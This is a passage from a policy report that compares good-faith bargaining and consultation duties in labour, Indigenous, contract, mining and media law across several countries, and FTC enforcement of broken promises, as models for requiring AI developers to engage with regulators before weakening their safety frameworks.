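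Monetary remedies are mostly unavailable too. In *Ex-Cell-O* (1970), an employer had refused to bargain while it challenged the union's certification (the NLRB's formal recognition that the union represents the employees). The NLRB decided that it had no power to make such an employer pay what the employees might have gained from prompt bargaining. That rule survived *Longmont United Hospital* (2026), in which two NLRB members voted to keep it and one to overrule it. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) described the ruling as the end of a campaign by the Biden-era general counsel to make refusing to bargain more expensive. The NLRB has since followed *Longmont* in at least one other case.

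The majority in *Longmont* argued that damages would compel an agreement indirectly, and that the Board would have to guess what the parties would have agreed to. It also argued that damages would penalise employers for going to court, because under American procedure an employer can get a court to review a certification only by refusing to bargain. The dissenter, David Prouty, answered that nothing currently deters employers from delaying. He thought the general counsel could prove the employees' loss from the employer's contracts at other plants, from comparable firms or from average wage rises.

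The main remaining remedy is an order to bargain, which OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2022) called "all but useless" because the law already required the employer to bargain. The NLRB can add to this order in some cases. For example, it ordered George Washington University Hospital to reverse its unilateral changes, compensate the affected employees and report on the progress of bargaining. In extreme cases of surface bargaining, the NLRB has made employers reimburse unions' negotiating costs.

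For AI, the delay may matter more than the missing damages. The union at George Washington filed its charge in March 2018, and the appeals court ruled in June 2025. A developer could release many generations of models in that time, and an order to discuss the first generation's safeguards would then be nearly useless. A legislature writing a new statute could avoid some of these problems. It could let developers challenge the choice of counterpart in court at the start, which would remove the majority's procedural objection in *Longmont*. It could also adopt Douglas's remedy and penalize proven bad faith by requiring the developer to keep its original promise for a fixed period.

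### Canada's duty to consult

Canadian law combines a similar duty with a much stronger remedy. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the province had allowed a forestry company to take over a timber licence on islands that the Haida people claim. The province argued that it owed the Haida no consultation until they proved their title in court. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding that the government must consult when it knows, or ought to know, that an Indigenous right may exist and it is considering action that could harm that right.

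How much the government must do depends on the strength of the Indigenous group's claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. For a weak claim or a minor effect, it may be enough to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. For a strong claim and a serious effect, the government may have to let the group make submissions and take part formally in the process, and then explain in writing how the group's concerns affected the decision. The government doesn't have to agree, and it may bargain hard. The group must not obstruct reasonable attempts to consult it.

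The Federal Court of Appeal applied these rules twice to the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada* (2018), it quashed the government's approval, partly because the regulator had wrongly left tanker traffic out of its assessment. The other reason was the final round of consultation, in which officials mostly recorded concerns and passed them on to ministers. They treated the regulator's findings as settled and wrongly believed that the government could not add its own conditions. The Coldwater people, for example, wanted a different route because they feared for the aquifer that supplies most of their drinking water, but nobody with the power to consider another route discussed it with them properly.

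The government then repeated that round. It appointed Frank Iacobucci, a retired Supreme Court judge, to oversee it, gave its teams authority to offer accommodations, and amended several conditions on the pipeline. It approved the project again in June 2019, less than ten months after losing in court. In *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada* (2020), the same court upheld the new approval, although several First Nations still opposed the pipeline. The court said that consultation had to be reasonable, not perfect, and that requiring it to continue until every group consented would give each group a veto.

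The two rulings differed largely because of the officials' authority and willingness to change something. The 2018 consultation was courteous and well documented, and the court still found it inadequate. A developer that sent junior policy staff to take careful notes for its executives would repeat the mistake.

The Canadian duty to consult binds governments, and in *Haida* the Court held that the forestry company owed no such duty. The obligation comes from the Crown's constitutional relationship with Indigenous peoples, which has no parallel between developers and regulators. But a legislature could borrow two features without the constitutional background. One is the sliding scale, under which a developer might only have to give notice of a change in wording but would have to engage at length before dropping a pledge to pause. The other is the remedy of quashing an approval. When the court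 quashed the approval, construction had to stop, which gave the government a strong reason to consult again quickly and properly.

The equivalent rule for AI would keep the old framework binding, and give a weakened version no legal effect, until the developer has engaged in good faith over the change. This could work where a statute such as SB 53 already makes frameworks binding, but not for a promise made only in a press release.

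### Contracts to negotiate

English judges have been far more sceptical. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business agreed to stop talking to other buyers while they negotiated with the Walfords, then sold it to someone else. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to enforce a duty to negotiate in good faith. Lord Ackner thought such a duty unworkable and at odds with a negotiator's freedom to pursue his own interests and threaten to walk away. If he may walk away for any reason, a court cannot decide whether his reason was proper. A promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period could be valid, but the Walfords' agreement had no time limit. The Walfords kept only £700 in damages for misrepresentation, which covered wasted expenses.

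American courts have been more willing to enforce an agreement to negotiate when the parties have already settled the main terms. In *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987), a lender and the newspaper company Tribune had signed a commitment letter for a $76 million loan. Interest rates then fell, and Tribune refused to proceed without assurance of a favourable accounting treatment that the letter had not made a condition. Judge Pierre Leval held that the letter bound both sides to negotiate the remaining details in good faith. They could still fail to agree on those details, but neither could abandon the deal or insist on conditions that contradicted the letter.

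In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), SIGA was developing a smallpox drug and needed money. It agreed to negotiate a licence with PharmAthene in line with a two-page term sheet. Once the drug looked more valuable, SIGA demanded upfront payments of $100 million instead of $6 million and more than doubled the royalties. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a finding of bad faith even though the term sheet was marked "non-binding", because SIGA had separately promised to negotiate on its basis.

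The court also held that PharmAthene could claim the profits it would have expected from the licence, because the trial judge had found that the companies would have reached an agreement if SIGA had negotiated honestly. The trial court later put these profits at about $113 million before interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015. By contrast, in *Goodstein v. City of New York* (1992), New York's highest court allowed a disappointed negotiator to recover only the money it had spent, on the ground that nobody is entitled to the profits of a contract that might never have existed.

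Under *Ex-Cell-O*, the labour board refuses to guess what an employer and a union would have agreed, but the Delaware courts did roughly that for two drug companies. The term sheet explains much of the difference, because it gave the judge a starting point and a record of terms both companies had once found acceptable. A union seeking its first contract has no comparable document.

A developer's published framework could serve as the term sheet, because it is detailed, the developer wrote it, and a court could compare any later proposal with it. Damages would still be a poor remedy, because a regulator loses no profit when a developer drops a test, and the public's loss is added risk that nobody can price with confidence. The contract cases also involve a party that agreed to negotiate. Most developers have made no such agreement about their safety promises, so the duty would have to come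 from a statute.

### Five tests for an AI developer

These fields of law developed separately, but judges in them repeatedly ask the same few questions, and a court could ask an AI developer those questions too.

| Test | Main cases | Evidence that would point to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision still open? | *Truitt* (Frankfurter), *Tsleil-Waututh* | Board minutes, a launch plan or a cancelled audit contract from before the first meeting |
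| Could the people at the meeting change anything? | *Atlanta Hilton*, *Tsleil-Waututh* | Instructions that limited staff to listening, or no sign that executives saw the regulator's proposals |
| Did the developer give true reasons and support them? | *Truitt*, *Detroit Edison* | Internal messages that give a different reason, or a refusal to show documents even to a vetted expert |
| Did it respond to proposals? | *Haida*, *District Hospital*, *SIGA* | The same reply to different proposals, or new demands that contradict its own framework |
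| Did it wait? | *Katz* | Version histories or system logs showing that it removed the safeguard before the talks ended |

The last test is the easiest to apply because software companies record changes to their systems in detail. Under a rule like the one in *Katz*, the date of a change would be enough to establish the breach, whatever the developer intended.

A court would have to weigh the evidence as a whole on the other four. A launch plan that assumes no auditor is suspicious, but companies routinely plan for several outcomes. A negotiator who needs a senior manager's approval may still have enough authority if the manager really considers what she brings back. A developer that gives a specific reason for rejecting each of six proposals has probably complied, even if the regulator finds all six reasons weak.

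Nearly all the useful evidence is inside the developer. A regulator would need the power to demand minutes and messages, and employees would need protection if they reported that the developer's real reason differed from its official one. Without these, a court would mostly see letters the developer's lawyers wrote with the court in mind.

### Is good faith too vague to enforce?

Some object that "good faith" is too vague for a company to follow or a judge to apply consistently. Lord Ackner made a version of this argument in *Walford*, and American experience gives it some support. When the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a finding of bad faith, it observed that few judicial tasks are as difficult as assessing good faith, because conduct that is sincere in one setting can be pretence in another.

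The George Washington case supports the critics even more strongly. In 2021 a divided Board found that the hospital had bargained hard but lawfully, citing the length of the talks, the number of proposals exchanged and the union's acceptance of many of the hospital's terms. The Board vacated that decision after discovering that one member of the majority had owned shares in a healthcare fund that invested in the hospital's parent company. In 2024 a new panel found bad faith on essentially the same facts. A developer's lawyer could fairly ask how a client is supposed to know its duty in advance if the members of a specialist agency can't agree on it afterwards.

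Many cases are clear, although the critics are right about the borderline ones. The employer in *Truitt* said it could not afford higher wages but refused to show any figures. The steel company in *Katz* changed terms that it was still negotiating with the union. The problem in both cases is clear without a theory of sincerity. Over time, court rulings under the vague standard produced some fairly precise rules, so other employers knew in advance what to avoid.

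Even English courts are less reluctant to judge good faith than *Walford* suggests. They require public bodies that consult people to do so while a proposal is still at a formative stage, to give enough reasons and time for an intelligent response, and to consider the responses conscientiously. These rules come from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. They apply to public authorities rather than private negotiators, but they show that English judges can assess whether one party properly considered what another said.

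The case law gives more support to a different worry, that a sophisticated party can learn to make a show of good faith. The hotel in Atlanta did not have to show the union its books because it had never quite claimed to be short of money. After a court ordered H. K. Porter to bargain, the company offered to discuss other ways of collecting the dues but still refused the clause the union wanted, and a Board official found that it had complied. Leading AI developers can afford equally careful lawyers and could meet a good-faith duty in the same way.

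A legislature could make sham engagement harder by writing precise rules into the statute, such as a fixed notice period and a written answer to each counterproposal. A court could check compliance with most of these rules without deciding what anyone was thinking. The statute would still need a general good-faith requirement to cover a developer that met every deadline but had already made up its mind, and the regulator would have to prove that from the company's own records.

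## Where engagement duties were adopted and where they were refused

In 2022 an Irish working group drafted a good-faith procedure for employers, with deadlines and a penalty, but three years later the government left it out of its plans. New Zealand has had a broader duty since 2000. American employers have had a good-faith duty since 1935, and Australia has applied the idea to mining companies and to Google and Facebook. Enough time has passed to observe the effects of a duty to engage in these countries, and of its absence in Ireland.

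### Ireland's one-meeting proposal

Irish workers have a constitutional right to join a union, but their employer has no duty to deal with it. If the employer refuses to talk, the union can ask the Labour Court, a state body for industrial disputes, for a recommendation under a 1969 act. The recommendation binds the union but not the employer. Under later acts, the union can ask the Labour Court to set binding pay and conditions, but unions rarely do. They have to show that the workers are worse off overall than comparable workers elsewhere, and other employers have no reason to share their pay data.

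SIPTU's *Consultation on Ireland’s Action Plan on the Promotion of Collective Bargaining* (2025) lists five cases in which the Labour Court recommended that an employer recognise SIPTU, Ireland's largest union. According to the union, all five employers refused. A sixth employer refused a similar recommendation from a contact point within the government's enterprise department, although it already bargained with SIPTU at two other Irish plants.

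In March 2021 Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's deputy prime minister, set up the LEEF High Level Working Group to review the system. (LEEF is the Labour Employer Economic Forum, where the government meets employers and unions.) Michael Doherty, a law professor at Maynooth University, chaired it. Its members included leaders of Ibec, the main employers' organisation, and of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions (ICTU). They started from the principles that forcing the parties to agree was neither possible nor desirable, but that workers who joined a union should get something from their membership.

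The group proposed the following procedure for employers that do not bargain with a union:

1. The union writes to the employer, asking to discuss the pay or conditions of a particular group of workers, and shows that it has enough members among them.
2. The two sides meet, normally within 30 days. The union sends an agenda beforehand, and the employer sends managers of the right level for the topics on it.
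3. The employer gives the union's points genuine consideration and replies in writing, with reasons.
4. If the employer refuses to meet or does not engage in good faith, the union can complain to the Labour Court, which may recommend what the employer should do.
5. If the employer ignores the recommendation, the union can complain again, and the Labour Court may issue a determination.
6. If the employer ignores the determination too, the Circuit Court must order it to comply, without hearing the employer or any further evidence.
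7. Disobeying that order is an offence with a financial penalty, for which the group suggested no amount.

The group deliberately set no percentage for the membership threshold. It noted that an existing law on informing and consulting employees uses 10%, but that law covers only larger employers, and the group wanted to include small ones. The group suggested requiring a "meaningful" level of membership and letting the Labour Court define it. A percentage would also be hard to set if employees were the counterpart for an AI developer, since a safety team might be 3% of the staff and still know the most about a particular promise.

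In return for its meeting, the union would have had to give up industrial action once it started the procedure and wait three years before applying to the Labour Court for another engagement. The proposal does not specify when the ban on industrial action would end, and it makes no exception to the three-year wait for a union whose employer had acted in bad faith.

After this process, the employer could still refuse everything, as long as it did so courteously, in writing and with reasons. Getting an enforceable order was also slow for such a modest obligation. The Labour Court had discretion over both of its decisions, so even a union with a well-founded complaint might not get an order.

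The group's list of good-faith duties is more demanding than the single meeting suggests. Neither side may mislead the other, rush the talks to prevent proper consideration, or take an extreme position to shut them down. But the duty to share information exempts anything confidential or commercially sensitive. An AI developer could plausibly claim that exemption for most of what a regulator would want to see, so an AI statute would need something closer to the vetted expert in *Detroit Edison*.

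### Why Ireland kept voluntarism

The proposal had a promising start. When the report came out in October 2022, Varadkar called Irish law "weak when parties refuse to engage", and the prime minister, Micheál Martin, promised the government would consider how best to implement its recommendations, according to The Irish Times. ICTU endorsed the recommendations. Danny McCoy, Ibec's chief executive and a member of the group, was more guarded and spoke of keeping the best parts of the existing system.

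That same month the European Union adopted a directive on minimum wages. A member state where collective agreements cover less than 80% of workers must publish a plan to promote collective bargaining, but does not have to reach 80%. In Ireland, the working group put coverage at about 34%, while researchers at University College Dublin estimated 43% for 2021. In a letter to ICTU, a junior minister said the government could legislate when it published the plan if it thought this necessary, as reported in The Irish Times' *Government must hold centre ground on workers rights* (2024).

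In spring 2025 the government consulted the public on a single mandatory meeting. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Public Consultation on Ireland’s Action Plan to Promote Collective Bargaining Report* summarizes the 80 responses. Unions said one meeting was too little. They wanted several, with deadlines and penalties, and a "bargaining order" against employers that did not engage in good faith. Small employers in particular doubted that the procedure was practical. The Licensed Vintners Association, which represents publicans, opposed any compulsory engagement, but Ibec accepted that one mandatory meeting might have a role under certain conditions.

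Ibec mainly demanded that the plan preserve voluntarism, which its *CEO Update* (2025) says has served Ireland well in good times and bad. Some employers also warned about investment. In its *Consultation on Ireland’s action plan on the promotion of collective bargaining* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Ireland (AmCham) asked the government to treat the country's attractiveness to foreign investors as a key consideration.

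The argument that the Irish proposal would deter investment is weaker than it looks for American companies, because they already have a duty to bargain at home that goes well beyond one meeting. They could answer that an American union normally has to win majority support first, whereas "meaningful" membership might be much less. No data can settle this, because no company has had to decide whether to invest under the proposal.

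Employers also argued that the constitution protects their freedom not to engage. Ibec's senior legal director, Pauline O'Hare, said in March 2026 that "constitutionally, a company has a right not to engage" (The Irish Times' *Action plan on collective bargaining not a threat to employers rights* (2026)). Irish courts have held that freedom of association does not entitle workers to have their union recognised, but it doesn't follow that parliament cannot require a meeting. SIPTU cites a 2023 study for the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission that found no constitutional barrier to a statutory right to collective bargaining. The working group heard from legal experts and thought it impossible to describe the constitutional position precisely. The constitutional objection seems doubtful, because Ireland already lets the Labour Court impose pay and conditions on an employer in some cases,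 which is more intrusive than requiring a meeting.

The government published the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland’s Action Plan to Promote Collective Bargaining 2026–2030* on 5 November 2025. Its 22 actions include €45,000 of research, a code of practice and talks about union access to workplaces, but not the good-faith procedure. The law firm Lewis Silkin observed that the plan does not mention the procedure at all.

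The department gave its reasons in the consultation report instead. It said that the mandatory meeting would require significant changes to the law, that it did not support penalties for employers that refuse to engage, and that it thought a code of practice would be more helpful. It also wanted to assess whether the meeting would benefit the economy and society. That is reasonable, but the government has planned no trial that could test this, and the research it commissioned is about the coverage and effects of bargaining in general.

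The plan does commit the government to studying compulsory mediation between a strike notice and the strike. The government was therefore willing to consider forcing the two sides to talk when a union was about to strike, but not when an employer refused to talk. One argument for the distinction is that strikes hurt third parties, while a refusal to meet usually doesn't. Third parties are the main concern with AI safety promises, so the Irish reasoning would support a duty to engage there better than it supports the government's own decision.

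ICTU's general secretary, Owen Reidy, thought the plan could bring meaningful progress, depending on how the government carried it out (The Irish Times' *Government publishes action plan on promoting collective bargaining*). The small Independent Workers Union called it "shallow and insufficient". By March 2026 the unions and Ibec disagreed about workplace access. O'Hare said employers would discuss the plan's proposals in good faith, but that the plan did not change what companies had to do. John King, SIPTU's general secretary, replied that the government would have to bring Ibec "back into line". That October Alan Dillon, the minister of state for employment, was still defending the plan (The Irish Times' *Government’s abandonment of living wage ‘shameful’, jobs conference hears*, 2026).

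Before the plan appeared, SIPTU pointed out that Dillon and the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, had both signed an election pledge to support legislation promoting collective bargaining. Their plan avoids extensive legislation and relies mostly on research, training and encouragement. An election pledge is also a voluntary commitment, and the unions had no legal way to make the ministers explain the change.

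### New Zealand's broader duty

New Zealand based its whole employment relations system on good faith. The Employment Relations Act 2000 requires employers, employees and unions to deal with each other in good faith and not to mislead each other. Since 2004 it has also required them to be active, constructive, responsive and communicative. In collective bargaining, the parties must meet, consider and respond to each other's proposals, and keep bargaining on other matters after they reach deadlock on one.

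The act requires a party that makes a claim in bargaining to provide the information reasonably necessary to support it, but the party can give confidential material to an independent reviewer instead of the other side. The reviewer decides whether the material should stay confidential and whether it supports the claim.

Another part of the act comes close to what an AI statute would need. An employer that proposes a decision likely to cost people their jobs must give them relevant information and a chance to comment before it decides. In 2011 the Employment Court held that Massey University owed staff in a restructuring more information about how it had chosen between them. In 2014 Parliament narrowed employees' right to see confidential information about other people, but kept the duty to consult. New Zealand employers have worked under that duty for two decades, which is good evidence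 that large organisations can still restructure when they have to explain themselves first. It is weaker evidence that they listen, because an employer can hold every meeting and still make the redundancies it planned.

New Zealand's Parliament has repeatedly changed whether good faith requires reaching agreement. The original act did not require a collective agreement. A 2004 amendment required the parties to conclude one unless they had a genuine reason not to, and an objection in principle to collective agreements did not count. A centre-right government removed that requirement in 2014, and a Labour-led government restored it in 2018. While in force, the requirement went beyond an engagement duty in the strict sense, because a party needed a good reason for not reaching agreement.

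The 2004 amendment also allowed the Employment Relations Authority, a specialist tribunal, to help parties in difficult or deadlocked negotiations and recommend terms, which they must consider but may reject. After a serious and sustained breach of good faith, the Authority can set the terms of the agreement, but only if the breach has significantly undermined the bargaining, the parties have exhausted all reasonable alternatives, and no other remedy would be effective.

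Those conditions are strict, and the power has rarely been used. The first dispute to meet them seems to have been between First Union and Jacks Hardware and Timber, which ran a large hardware store in Dunedin. The Employment Court upheld the use of the power in that dispute in 2015, eleven years after Parliament created it, and there have been few cases since. Employers may behave better because they fear the power, or unions may not apply because the conditions are nearly impossible to meet. The long wait for a first success makes the second explanation at least as likely.

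The act did not reverse the decline of New Zealand's unions. Roughly a fifth of employees belonged to a union in 2000, and about a sixth did two decades later. In the private sector, only about one worker in ten is a member. In 2022 Parliament passed the stronger Fair Pay Agreements Act, which provided for industry-wide bargaining and let the authority set terms if talks failed. A new government repealed it in December 2023, before anyone had concluded an agreement.

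### First contracts in the United States

Under the American duty to bargain, the labour board cannot set terms. The duty's hardest test is the first contract after a union wins recognition, because many employers fought the union during the election and have no settled relationship with it.

In *No Holds Barred* (2009), Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, found that 52% of unions that won recognition elections between 1999 and 2003 had no contract a year later, and 37% still had none after two years. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that a first contract took 465 days on average. That average covers only unions that eventually got a contract, so it understates how long a typical new union can expect to wait.

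These figures do not measure how often employers broke the law. First contracts are hard to write because the parties have to settle everything from holidays to discipline, and a union can cause delay by asking for too much. But the law gives employers an incentive to delay. A new union's majority status is normally secure for only a year after certification. After that, employees who have seen no results can petition to remove the union, and some of those who voted for it will have left. The board can extend the year if the employer bargained in bad faith, but only after a case that may take years.

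Nearly half of the unions in Bronfenbrenner's study had a contract within a year, although no official could impose one. Some had the power to strike, and some faced employers willing to reach an agreement. The duty to bargain may also have helped, but the data cannot separate its effect from those of these other factors.

Canada is a useful contrast because its labour laws are similar in many ways, but most of its jurisdictions provide for first-contract arbitration. If the parties can't agree on a first contract, a labour board or an arbitrator may settle the terms, usually subject to conditions that vary by province. The economist Susan Johnson compared jurisdictions with and without this power over time and reported in 2010 that it reduced strikes and lockouts over first contracts by about half, though fewer stoppages don't necessarily mean better contracts for workers. Arbitrators rarely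 have to impose terms, but the possibility that they might gives both sides a reason to reach their own agreement.

### Mining on native title land

Australia's Native Title Act 1993 requires companies to engage with people who have far less money than they do. Before a state grants certain mining rights over land where Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people hold or claim native title, the state and the company must negotiate with them in good faith, with a view to reaching agreement. If they have not agreed after six months, any party can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to decide whether the grant may go ahead.

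The tribunal cannot decide in favour of a grant if the company or the government failed to negotiate in good faith. In principle this is a powerful sanction, since bad faith means more delay, but the courts have not made the duty very demanding. In *FMG Pilbara v Cox* (2009), the tribunal had found that a mining company's talks never got beyond an early stage. The Full Federal Court held that the act does not require negotiations to reach any particular stage, so a company can act in good faith even if the six months end with little progress.

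If good faith is not in dispute, the tribunal can allow the grant, allow it with conditions, or refuse it. It almost never refuses. Lawyers usually count only three refusals in the act's first two decades. The first was in 2009, when the tribunal rejected a potash project on a salt lake in Western Australia that has great spiritual importance for the Martu people. The company went back to the Martu and later reached an agreement with them.

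The tribunal also cannot award native title holders a share of profits or royalties based on production, which they can obtain by agreement. A mining company therefore knows that if talks fail, it will probably still get its lease and pay less than it might have promised. Tony Corbett and Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh argued in 2006 that the tribunal's record weakened Aboriginal negotiators for this reason. Most parties still settle, because companies value speed and good local relations, but native title holders negotiate knowing that the tribunal would probably rule against them.

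A recent dispute over gas shows that refusing to agree may achieve little. In 2022 members of the Gomeroi people voted overwhelmingly against an agreement with the energy company Santos, which wanted to drill near Narrabri in New South Wales. They argued before the tribunal that Santos had not negotiated in good faith. The tribunal disagreed and allowed the leases. In 2024 the Full Federal Court set that decision aside because the tribunal had not properly weighed the public interest in relation to climate change, but rejected the good-faith complaint. The tribunal reconsidered the case in 2025 and allowed the leases again.

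### Google, Meta and the news

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, a 2021 law, tried to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Any platform the Treasurer designates must bargain in good faith with registered news businesses. If they can't agree on payment, the dispute goes to an arbitration panel, and each side submits a final offer. The panel normally has to choose one of the two, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

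Facebook (now Meta) blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021 in response to the bill. It restored the news after the government agreed to changes, including a promise to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Google and Meta then signed agreements with most of the large publishers. A Treasury review in 2022 counted more than 30 agreements and concluded that the platforms would probably not have made them without the code. Rod Sims, who had chaired the competition regulator, estimated that they were worth over A$200 million a year.

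The platforms made these deals without any treasurer using the power to designate them. They paid to avoid designation, and they chose whom to pay. Meta refused to deal with the public broadcaster SBS and the academic site The Conversation, and neither could take Meta to arbitration because it had not been designated.

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its agreements, which press reports valued at about A$70 million a year. It said news was a tiny part of what people saw on Facebook. The government had threatened to designate Meta under the code, but doing so was risky because Meta could escape the code by removing news, as it had done in Canada in August 2023 in response to a similar law. The government did not designate Meta. In June 2024 the publisher and broadcaster Nine cited the lost money as one reason for cutting about 200 jobs.

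In December 2024 ministers proposed a different method, a charge on large platforms that they could offset by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so a platform could no longer avoid payment by dropping it. Ministers were in effect admitting that the code's threat had stopped working on Meta.

The Australian deals lasted as long as the platforms thought arbitration was likely and would be expensive. Similarly, the Accord's signatories may be more willing to hire auditors now because they want to prevent stricter legislation. If so, their willingness could fade once they decide that Congress won't act.

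### What these comparisons can show

Ireland and New Zealand seem like a natural pair to compare because both are small, English-speaking democracies with legal systems derived from England's. New Zealand adopted a duty to bargain in good faith and Ireland refused one, yet collective agreements cover only about a fifth of workers in New Zealand and at least a third in Ireland. A naive reader would conclude that the duty reduces bargaining.

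The more likely explanation is history. New Zealand dismantled its compulsory arbitration system in 1991, and union membership collapsed before the good-faith duty existed. Ireland spent the same years under national pay agreements between the government, employers and unions. Countries also tend to adopt a duty to engage when bargaining is in trouble or when unions have political allies in office, so countries with the duty differ from the others even before it takes effect.

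Comparisons are more reliable when the cases differ in fewer ways. Johnson's study used Canadian jurisdictions that changed their laws at different times, which removes many of the differences between whole countries. The news code allows a before-and-after comparison of the same companies in the same market. They made no comparable payments before the threat and reached more than 30 agreements after it, and Meta withdrew when the threat lost force. Neither comparison is an experiment, but both offer better evidence about cause and effect than comparing Ireland with New Zealand.

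Every employer in New Zealand owes reasons to a counterpart, so even this rough comparison shows that businesses can operate under such a duty. But no foreign case can show how much safer the duty would make an AI developer. Employers and unions argue mainly over money, so they can compromise on an amount, and both soon see the result. A dispute over whether a model needs another test is harder to settle by compromise, and the parties may never learn which of them was right.

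### Breaking a deadlock

Sceptics of process duties often claim that talks change results only when someone can decide the matter if they fail. The cases support much of this claim.

| Arrangement | What can happen if talks fail | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Irish working group's proposal | The employer keeps its terms, and the union waits three years | Never enacted |
| American duty to bargain | The employer may impose its last offer after an impasse | 52% of new unions had no contract after a year |
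| New Zealand's duty | A tribunal can recommend terms, or fix them after serious bad faith | Very few cases of fixing |
| Canadian first-contract arbitration | A labour board or arbitrator can set the terms | About half as many stoppages over first contracts |
| Australian native title | A tribunal decides whether the project may proceed | Most parties settle, and the tribunal almost never refuses |
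| Australian news code | An arbitrator chooses between final offers, if the government has designated the platform | Over 30 deals, which Meta then let lapse |

Ireland's Joint Labour Committees, which set minimum pay and conditions for particular industries, provide further evidence. Each committee needs both employers and unions, so either side can stop it by staying away. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment lists nine committees, of which only three are active. The working group wanted the Labour Court to draft the pay order itself if employers declined several opportunities to take part. It expected the "mere existence" of this fallback to persuade employers to participate. The government rejected the idea as inconsistent with voluntarism, so nobody has tested it.

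One of the three active committees covers early childhood education, where the state helps pay for higher wages, so employers have a reason to negotiate even though nobody can force them to. This weakens the claim that only a decision-maker can get employers to negotiate, since money can evidently do so too. A regulator could offer an AI developer a similar incentive, such as faster approval for government contracts, in return for serious engagement.

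The Trans Mountain case also counts against the claim, because the court got the Canadian government to redo its consultation properly even though the court had no power to write the pipeline's conditions itself. Many American unions also reach a first contract without an arbitrator.

Native title has the opposite problem. A tribunal can decide the matter if the parties don't agree, but this may leave the weaker side worse off. The parties know roughly what the tribunal will decide, and they bargain accordingly. Adding a decision-maker helps the weaker side only if the expected decision is better for it than deadlock.

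A more accurate version of the sceptics' claim is that engagement changes results when the stronger party would lose something if the talks failed. That loss could be an arbitrator's ruling, a quashed approval, a strike, a missed subsidy or a long delay. Under the Irish proposal, an employer that met the union and explained its refusal would lose nothing, and the union could not even threaten to strike while the procedure lasted.

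A developer under a bare engagement duty would be in the same comfortable position as that employer. Some developers would still change their minds, because they would discover a cheaper way to keep the safeguard or find that they could not write down a reason they were willing to defend. These benefits are real but depend on a developer that can be persuaded or embarrassed.

A legislature could make the consequences of failed talks more serious without giving a regulator control over every framework. It could require a standstill of 60 or 90 days after unsuccessful talks, which would matter to a company racing to release a model. It could follow New Zealand and let a tribunal fix the terms after serious bad faith, but with conditions that are easier to meet than New Zealand's, which nobody met for eleven years. Or it could borrow the final-offer method from the news code, so that the developer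 would propose its weakened safeguard, the regulator would propose an alternative, and a technical panel would choose between them.

The last option would probably change results the most, but it would go beyond a duty to engage, because a panel that can choose the regulator's wording could make the developer follow a safeguard it never accepted. Supporters often present the engagement duty as a compromise that leaves companies free to decide, but the duty has to limit that freedom if it is to work on a company that has already made up its mind, and the standstill limits it the least.

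## How regulators enforce promises and process duties

A standstill after failed talks does little unless some agency can detect when a developer breaks it and penalize the breach. Two American agencies have experience with parts of that work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that break promises to the public. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has policed good faith in negotiations over television signals since 2000.

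### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC has to prove that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect those consumers' choices or conduct. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so honesty is no defence under section 5, whereas SB 53 excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith.

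The FTC began applying this law to voluntary promises in the late 1990s, when the United States had no general privacy statute and websites were starting to post privacy policies that no law required. It brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The FTC alleged that the company had shared certain details about users after telling them it would not do so without their permission. In 2002 the agency went further in a case against the drug maker Eli Lilly, arguing that the company's promise of confidentiality also implied that it took reasonable steps to protect that confidentiality. An Eli Lilly employee had accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who received reminders about Prozac, an antidepressant.

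Privacy policies resemble AI safety frameworks in that the company writes the document, publishes it to win trust, and can change it. But a privacy policy usually describes what the company does now, while many safety commitments concern the future. A developer that sincerely promises an audit and later drops it has not lied, but the privacy cases suggest it would be in legal trouble if it left the promise on a web page that customers still read as current. The FTC would have a weaker case if the promise appeared only in a dated press release.

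The FTC has also objected to companies rewriting a promise and applying the new version to existing customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, had told customers that it would not rent out their personal information without consent. It did so, then changed its policy to allow the rentals, including for existing customers. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the change to those customers was unfair, and the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. An AI developer that rewrote its safety framework could answer that its users gave nothing in return for it, but a business that signed a long contract because of a promised audit would have a stronger complaint.

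### Consent orders and the cheap first breach

Most companies that the FTC pursues settle by accepting a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. The company usually admits nothing but agrees not to mislead consumers. Orders in privacy and security cases often also require a written compliance programme, regular assessments by an outside expert, and records that the FTC can inspect. An order can therefore turn a vague public promise into specific process duties. For example, if the FTC found that a developer had lied about an audit, it could seek an order requiring a real one.

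The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can seek civil penalties, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, when a company breaks an existing order or a formal rule. It can also seek them from a company that knew the agency had already condemned the same practice in a contested case, but it has no such case about AI safety promises. For years the FTC also used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the section does not authorise this. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower process if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

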